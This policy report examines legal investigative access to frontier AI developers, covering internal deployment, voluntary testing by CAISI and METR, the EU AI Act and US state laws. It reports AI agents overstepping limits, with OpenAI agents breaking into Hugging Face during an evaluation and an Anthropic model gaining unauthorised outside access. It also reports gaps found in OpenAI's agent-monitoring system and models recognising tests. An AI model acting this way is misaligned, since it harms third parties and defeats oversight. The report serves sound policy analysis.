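# Should There Be Lawful Investigative Access to Frontier AI Development Programs?

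## What would lawful access to an AI developer consist of?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train most of them. In this report, a developer is any organisation that trains one, which could include a government body. Outsiders learn much less about the models a developer keeps for its own use than about the ones it sells. Investigative access would be a legal right to examine a developer's models, records or premises, or to question its staff, whether or not the developer agrees. Governments already have similar rights in other industries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites the US nuclear regulator, whose inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug makers, who must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols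 and results before and during testing. Whether states or international bodies should have such a right over AI developers depends largely on what it would include.

### From training run to release

A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that fix how strongly the parts of a network connect, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers produce them. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want, penalise the ones they don't, test the result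 and repeat until the model meets their specification. They then add filters, tools and an interface, and put the system to use.

A developer may give a new model to customers or use it in its own work, before or without any public release. The second practice, called internal deployment, is the main difficulty for anyone who wants to check on a developer. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank, estimated that companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. OpenAI, for instance, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

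Internal versions can also differ in kind from public ones. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Such access lets a model help build its successor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, urged developers in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, because by the time of a pre-release test the model may already have been used in this way.

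All of this work leaves traces. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list more than thirty kinds of evidence that an outside examiner could ask for. Sorted by stage, the main ones look like this:

| Stage | Traces |
|---|---|
| Training run | Training logs, compute records, code, saved copies of the weights |
| Testing | Test questions, scores, samples of the model's output, risk assessments |
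| Decision to use or release | Approval emails, request tickets, minutes of meetings |
| Internal deployment | Usage logs, monitoring alerts, incident reports, what staff remember |
| Public release | Published safety documents, user complaints, outside research |

Without the developer's help, outsiders can see only the traces in the bottom row. Users complain about a released model, researchers study it and competitors scrutinize it, but none of this happens with a model that stays inside the company.

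### What sets investigative access apart

Developers already disclose some information to the public and the authorities, in some places because the law requires it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a system in which companies disclose and government bodies check. But Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in SB 53 or in New York's similar RAISE Act, so officials have to rely on the developer's own description. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its means of evaluation. Investigative access would let someone test whether what a developer discloses is true.

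Voluntary testing gives outsiders access on the developer's terms. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests models under agreements with their developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies provided access to their most capable internal models and a range of non-public information, but each could withdraw silently at any point before approving what METR would publish about it.

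A private audit can go deeper still. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. It differs from an investigation when the developer refuses to hand over a document. Under their scheme, the auditor should draw an adverse inference and may write a damning report, whereas an investigator with a legal right to the document can get it. The distinction is less clear if the law requires developers to submit to audits, as some schemes would.

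### Five choices

A right of access can come from a voluntary agreement, a contract, a statute or a treaty. A developer can leave a voluntary agreement whenever it wishes. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework through which US agencies can test a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners. A contract binds more firmly, but only those who sign it, so a government that writes audit terms into its purchases reaches only the companies that want to sell to it. A statute binds every developer in the jurisdiction. A treaty binds states, which must then open up their companies and perhaps their own programs. Only a statute or a treaty gives access "whether or not the developer agrees" in the full sense.

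Inspections can be routine, on a schedule or at random, or for cause, after an incident, a tip or a discrepancy in the records. For-cause inspection spares well-behaved developers, but Kwon and Casper show how easily officials could lack a cause to inspect others. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of 2025, would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask and what for. A company that used a powerful model only internally could break the law for years without giving them a reason to investigate. The America First Policy Institute says the US government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. Brundage and colleagues would vary the frequency by subject, reviewing governance once or twice a year, training runs and releases as they happen, and fast-changing software through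 continuous automated monitoring.

The scheme must also specify what a developer has to open to investigators. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access adds the weights and internal workings. Access can also extend beyond the model to records, staff and premises. Examining only the flagship product is a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Developers keep many versions at once, including research models and tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a true finding about one version can be badly misleading about the company as a whole.

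The choice of inspector matters as much as what the inspector can see. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, who can offer higher salaries than a government agency and, being separate from the state, are less likely to conduct politically motivated investigations. Even so, they expect the most demanding checks to need government involvement. A regulator brings legal authority and continuity, while police and courts look for evidence of a particular offence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would monitor whether national regimes keep to common safeguards. The America First Policy Institute would send models to the National Security Agency and the Treasury, among others, partly so that those agencies can use the models to strengthen US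 cyber defences. Because that purpose differs from inspection, a developer asked to admit an intelligence service could reasonably want to know which of the two it was agreeing to.

Finally, lawful access needs to include a consequence for bad findings. An inspector might only report a problem, or might order a correction or halt the work. An article in Just Security points out that SB 53 makes companies report on their safeguards but stops short of halting deployment. The article favours a power to pause a model before its broad release, without restricting training or testing. Such a power would not address a dangerous model that the developer never meant to release. Belfield goes further and would halt large training runs that fail to meet set standards, such as advance notice to the government. Inspection and punishment can also be left to different bodies. The IAEA, for example, verifies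 compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

### An undisclosed internal model

Suppose a developer's published framework sets a danger threshold. Once a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, staff may not use it until certain safeguards are in place. A government official suspects that staff have been using such a model inside the company for six weeks. To confirm a violation, the official must establish that the model exists, that its abilities cross the threshold, and that staff are using it without the safeguards.

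Public reports supply little beyond the threshold, because the safety documents that accompany a release describe the released model. A mandatory report on internal use would be more informative. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that it cover how internal models differ in ability from public ones, how long they run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They concede that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators could keep the written statement and use it if it later proved false. That seems right for a developer that expects an inspection eventually. Without the power to inspect, an official would have to wait for an accident or a leak to find out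 that the statement was false.

Black-box tests of the public product examine the wrong model, since investigators need to know what the internal one can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, adds that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester's queries and doctor the answers. If the developer hands over the internal model itself, a successful attack on a practice network would show that the model is capable of such attacks. A failed attack would be much weaker evidence that it isn't, because some abilities appear only under skilled prompting or after further training. White-box access reduces this uncertainty by letting testers train away the model's refusals and study its internal activity. But testers still see only the model that the developer chose to hand over, and they can't tell from its weights who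 has been using it.

The developer's records would probably be the decisive evidence. If its chips ran for 40 million hours last quarter and the declared projects account for 30 million, the official can ask what the other 10 million were used for. Test results would show whether staff had measured the model against the threshold, usage logs would show who was working with it, and approval emails would show who had allowed it. All this assumes that the records are complete and honest. Brundage and colleagues judge that even a months-long audit using samples of the logs would catch negligence and cherry-picked test results but could miss an undisclosed training run. To rule one out, auditors would need continuous monitoring and would have to match all significant computing to known activities. They estimate that this would cost several million dollars a year, compared with $300,000 to $600,000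 for a short audit of one system. In January 2026 they thought this level of scrutiny very difficult at best and guessed that it might become practical in early 2027 if serious investment began soon, so a statute could grant the right to such an audit well before anyone is able to carry it out.

A visit to the data centre would establish rather little on its own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* observes that it is a large leap from finding a data centre to determining how its owner uses it. Racks of chips look much the same whatever they are computing. The visit is worthwhile when inspectors use it to check the records, by counting chips, looking for tampering and copying logs at the source before anyone can edit them.

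The official could also question staff under oath. An engineer could reveal that a model exists, what the company calls it and where its test results are, so the official would know what to request. The oath helps because an engineer who lies can be prosecuted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that treaty inspectors conduct similar interviews, on neutral ground and with guarantees of safety for those who talk. But an engineer may know only part of the project, and a small deployment needs only a few people, so the official could interview dozens of honest employees without hearing about it. Even if testimony leads the official to the right model, somebody still has to test it, because an engineer may sincerely believe that it has crossed a threshold when nobody has measured whether it has.

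Even an official with full access might end up arguing with the developer over what terms mean. SB 53 calls for large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the law never defines the term. A model that engineers retrain every day can gradually go from experiment to routine use, with no identifiable moment of deployment. The developer also wrote the threshold, so it will have its own view of whether a given test score crosses it.

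### Why people disagree

Supporters of access, who come from different camps, argue that the public cannot rely on developers' own accounts, because the company judging whether a model is safe is also racing to use and sell it. The America First Policy Institute finds it unthinkable that a company should keep advanced cyber capabilities secret from the US government, while Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Washington to get a closer look at how firms use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Opponents fear theft, coercion and delay. Each additional person with access to the weights is someone from whom a rival or foreign intelligence service might get them, and some critics expect intruders to exploit any access route built for the authorities, the same objection they make to exceptional access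 to encrypted data. A government that can investigate a company at will can also punish one it dislikes. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described a reported 30-day federal review during which a developer's own employees would have only limited access to the model they had submitted, which could slow work at a company that relies on its newest model to write its code.

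## What do outsiders learn when access is voluntary?

The largest American developers already admit some outsiders. Government testers examine their models before release, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, has spent weeks inside two of the companies. If these outsiders learn most of what matters, a legal right of access would add little benefit to justify the risks of theft and coercion.

### Three American arrangements

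CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from its parent agency, NIST, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. NIST announced tests, joint research and information-sharing, but no right to read a developer's records, question its staff or enter its premises.

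Any of the five labs can decline a test or leave altogether. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, CAISI can neither subpoena documents nor delay a release, so a company that found a dangerous ability in its model could lawfully skip the test and release the model anyway. The company would risk damage to its reputation and new legislation. The Next Web doubts, however, that an administration that has said it prefers light regulation can use the threat of legislation effectively.

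The executive order of 2 June 2026 opened a separate channel, run by security agencies. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), agencies had 60 days to devise a classified benchmarking process, and the National Security Agency has the final say on which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The developer of a covered model may then offer it for the 30-day test, and selects the trusted partners together with the government. An earlier draft of the order reportedly asked for up to 90 days. The order creates no licensing requirement and sets no consequence for a company that declines. Arnold & Porter thinks this could leave agencies room to devise incentives. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that CAISI, which had been doing the government's testing, has no role in the order.

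The terms of this second channel are secret. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates asked the president to publish them. Without the framework, the public can't tell how much access a participating developer has to give.

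On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed an accord on safety. The companies promised to put internal controls in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They were already doing some of this, or had already promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

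The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a date breaks only a voluntary pledge. The companies also hire their own auditors, whereas some bills before Congress would require auditors to hold a licence.

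Developers can also choose which of these arrangements to join. Microsoft lets CAISI test its models but has not signed the accord, while Meta signed the accord but was not one of CAISI's five partners in May.

Britain relies on developers' consent too. Its government-run AI Security Institute tested Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some people dismissed that decision as a publicity move. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the institute found Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take humans 20 hours. Voluntary testing worked well here because it gave the public an independent reason to believe a claim that the developer had an interest in making.

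### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has had access to much more than models. In its early 2026 pilot, METR could read the written reasoning of four companies' internal models, and it gave each company a private report. Its later reviews looked more closely at how two of those companies work.

Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees was at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of access. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

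METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of running the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR wrote that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgment substantially uncertain as well.

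METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it implies.

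Anthropic's reason for not publishing the evidence seems fair to me, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help its rivals. It is a much weaker reason for keeping the evidence from a regulator, who isn't building a competing model. Brundage and colleagues propose this split for audits, with a redacted report for the public and the full report for the board and, in some cases, the regulator.

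METR's access corrected the public record in one respect. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

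Having access has not stopped METR from publicly criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review arguing that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, and METR thought the sample size and the framing of the questions made the results weak evidence about the overall risk.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried it out from 21 July to 11 August. They could read OpenAI's internal codebase, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found gaps in the system's coverage. OpenAI's researchers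 and security staff received a 61-page report, and METR published a post about the exercise in October.

OpenAI has since told METR that it patched every vulnerability found in the exercise that affects its production safeguards. METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The exercise also excluded changes OpenAI was already making to the system in July. METR needs another invitation to check the repairs, but an inspector with a legal right of access could return without one.

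### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

Those reviews were scheduled. An incident in July shows what outsiders learn when something goes wrong and no review is planned. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a solution to the problem they had been given.

The sequence of events comes from several accounts, including Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's own timeline as summarised in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives the date OpenAI went public.

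| Date (2026) | Who knew what | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June to 13 July | The period METR later examined, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack on an unsanctioned message board | METR |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects an intruder and responds | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose. OpenAI contacts it to ask about being affected | The Record; Willison |
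| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on one of its own internal systems and starts revoking credentials | Willison |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, hears that it already has, and realises that the two incidents are one | Willison |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The Record |

OpenAI's first public account was less clear. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said that its security team discovered the anomalous activity, that Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems, and that the two teams then made contact. A reader could easily miss that OpenAI made the link only four days after Hugging Face had gone public. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. A few days later, Hugging Face published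 a 23-page reconstruction. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's much shorter account.

In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a list of key events and a plan to harden its research systems. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and METR stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those noted in the text. But the three had set out to understand the agents' behaviour over less than three weeks, not the decisions managers had made beforehand. The public learned about those at the end of September, when, Duball notes, the New York Times reported from company emails that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in. An investigator with a right to the company's records could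 have asked for such emails in July.

That right would not have helped much in the first days. An inspector visiting OpenAI on 17 July would probably have found nobody who connected the company with the break-in. Some laws now impose a duty to report incidents, but that helps little before the company has noticed one, and in this case the victim noticed first. Access would have been most useful after 20 July, when the company knew what had happened and could choose how much to disclose.

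### What a test can't settle

Most government access so far consists of testing models. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) described the limits of testing from the outside and argued that auditors of leading models had mostly worked with black-box access alone. An auditor who tries ten thousand prompts without getting a dangerous answer has some evidence that the model is safe, but there are practically endless other prompts, and one of them might work. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a dangerous answer more likely, and so search far more efficiently.

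The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. These help an auditor decide what to test. CAISI receives models without safeguards, which solves part of the problem because refusals no longer hide what a model can do. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

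Brundage and colleagues turn these differences into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much an auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They considered this the highest level achieved in practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something significant.

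METR's work later in the year arguably came close to AAL-2 in depth, because its staff read code and internal data and talked to engineers. But each review covered only one topic, while AAL-2 calls for a view of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues also observe that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A law could take those decisions away from the developer without giving auditors more access than METR had.

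### Would compulsion destroy candour?

Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that it gets evaluators a candor no statute can order. A company that wants an honest review will point the evaluator to a worrying result the evaluator would not have known to request. Under compulsion, the same company might send lawyers who answer only what they are asked. Ball and Frazier raise a related worry about government testing, which is that developers will conclude that cooperation leads to leaks if the agencies that receive information about a model are careless with it.

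There is decent evidence that voluntary access produces candour. Developers give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed. Anthropic let METR read a private report that was less reassuring than the public one, and OpenAI opened its codebase to people whose job was to find weaknesses in its monitoring. I expect a reluctant company would have made all of this slower and harder.

But these companies chose to take part, so we can infer little from their behaviour about a developer that would rather keep outsiders away. Part of their motive may also be fear that access would otherwise become mandatory. Ball and Frazier, who favour the voluntary route, urge developers to recognise that it is the arrangement most likely to prevent a mandatory one, and The Next Web interprets the CAISI agreements similarly. If that is right, some of the companies' candour depends on a credible threat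 of compulsion and could fade with it. Employees also have their jobs to consider, particularly since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that one of them says was about communication with METR.

No one has yet observed the same developer under both systems, so the size of the effect is a guess. A statute could leave voluntary reviews in place and let officials use their powers only when a developer refuses access or an incident needs explaining. Even then, engineers may speak less freely to METR if a regulator can later demand METR's notes. Lawmakers could bar the regulator from obtaining those notes, but it would then lose evidence that might show a developer had lied.

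## Which laws already let officials demand access?

The European Union can demand a developer's documents and access to its models, though probably not entry to its offices. In the United States, new state laws on frontier AI require reports but don't authorize inspections. Some much older federal statutes would let officials copy records, inspect premises and question staff under oath, but officials have hardly used these powers on AI. China's regulators can make companies explain how their public AI services work, but the main rule doesn't cover models that aren't offered to the public.

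### The EU's AI Act, article by article

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, anyone who puts such a model on the European market must document how they trained and tested it. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations falls into this category. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Only the European Commission enforces the duties, through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

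An inquiry would normally start with Article 91 of the EU AI Act. The Commission can request the documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess the developer's compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent. Usage logs and approval emails would probably be the decisive evidence in a case about an undisclosed internal model. They aren't on the list of mandatory documents, but the Commission could request them as additional information.

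Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its advisory panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to test the model. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or through further technical means, including source code. An interface gives roughly the black-box access that voluntary testers already have. Source code reveals more, but it is separate from the weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention. The Commission could reasonably argue that "further technical means" include the weights, though a developer worried about theft would probably disagree.

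Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so in those cases access has to come first. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers, withholding access to a model or failing to carry out Article 93 measures. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The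 article doesn't let officials seize a model if its developer refuses access. A company could in principle pay the fine and keep refusing, but it would risk losing the European market.

### Can the Commission enter the building?

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no right to enter a model developer's premises or question its employees. It has both rights in other fields. In competition cases, Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 lets its officials arrive unannounced, enter offices, copy business records, seal rooms and ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents. If a company refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties until it complies. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal on a door.

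The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives the Commission similar powers over the very largest platforms and search engines. Under Article 69, inspectors can also require a company to explain its algorithms, IT systems and handling of data. The EU adopted that law in 2022, two years before the AI Act, so legislators had a model for an inspection power and probably left it out of the later law deliberately. The Commission can't use these existing powers to enforce the AI Act, because a competition inspection has to concern a suspected breach of competition law, and one under the Digital Services Act has to concern the platform's duties under that act.

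The AI Office may also be able to enter a developer's premises through its powers over AI products. When a company builds an AI system, such as a chatbot, on its own model, Article 75 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that system. Under the EU's general regulation on product checks, these authorities can make unannounced inspections and enter business premises. But the inspection would be to check the chatbot's compliance, and a developer could object if officials used it to examine an unreleased model in the same building. Officials also cannot use any of these powers outside the EU, and most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States.

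Amendments have mostly concerned other parts of the Act, and the August 2026 start date for the powers over model developers did not change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems and put the AI Office in sole charge of systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Under the proposal, later implementing rules would define the Office's powers over those systems, which could widen or narrow the route through Article 75.

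The Act's scope may be a more serious gap. The duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That covers models intended for customers, but a developer that never meant to sell a model could argue that it was never on the market.

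### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under EU competition law, a company must answer a formal decision but may decline a simple request, although it can be fined if it gives a misleading answer. Article 101 of the AI Act, as written, also allows fines for failing to comply with a request. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reported that more than 30 recipients were asked about two areas, the safety of the most advanced models and copyright and transparency.

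After the summer's break-ins, the Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent requests to both companies, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). One incident was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the Office opened an investigation, but Virkkunen spoke only of requests.

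OpenAI itself reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, Fischer and Presta note, but it isn't clear that the company had to. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. The attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's non-binding guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents, according to Bot Mutiny.

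So far the Commission has used its stronger powers mainly as a warning. In September a spokesman said that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered this remark new in connection with specific incidents. Public accounts up to early December describe written requests but no Article 92 evaluation or fine. Staffing may be part of the reason. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would evaluate models, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Four months is also a short time to get from a first letter to a fine, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence of whether the Act will work.

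### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the three laws are similar. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with large revenues, which in California means more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and a transparency report with each new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

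| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Mandatory for large developers |
| Filings on ownership and business | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

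The incident reports will probably be rare. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. The definition centres on death, injury and other catastrophic harm, but also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore make headlines around the world without the developer having to report it to California.

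None of the three laws gives officials a right of inspection. The rewritten text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on reporting, violations, developer disclosure and rulemaking, but none on inspections. Officials in New York and Illinois can learn from ownership filings which companies exist and who controls them. In Illinois, outside auditors will examine large developers, but the state neither licenses nor supervises the auditors.

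California and New York both considered stronger requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, which legislators removed after fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The signed law only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

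State officials can still use general investigative powers. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own published framework, and can subpoena records and witnesses when investigating a suspected violation. Attorneys general in New York and Illinois can issue similar subpoenas when they suspect a business of fraud. An official who suspected that a developer was ignoring its danger threshold could use such a subpoena to get emails, test results and sworn testimony. The process would take time, the developer could challenge the subpoena in court, and the official would need some reason to begin investigating. A subpoena for records also covers only those that already exist, so it wouldn't produce a new test of the model.

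### Old federal powers

Congressional committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject on which Congress could legislate, which plainly includes AI safety. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A committee's interest also depends on who chairs it, so subpoenas are an unreliable basis for regular checks.

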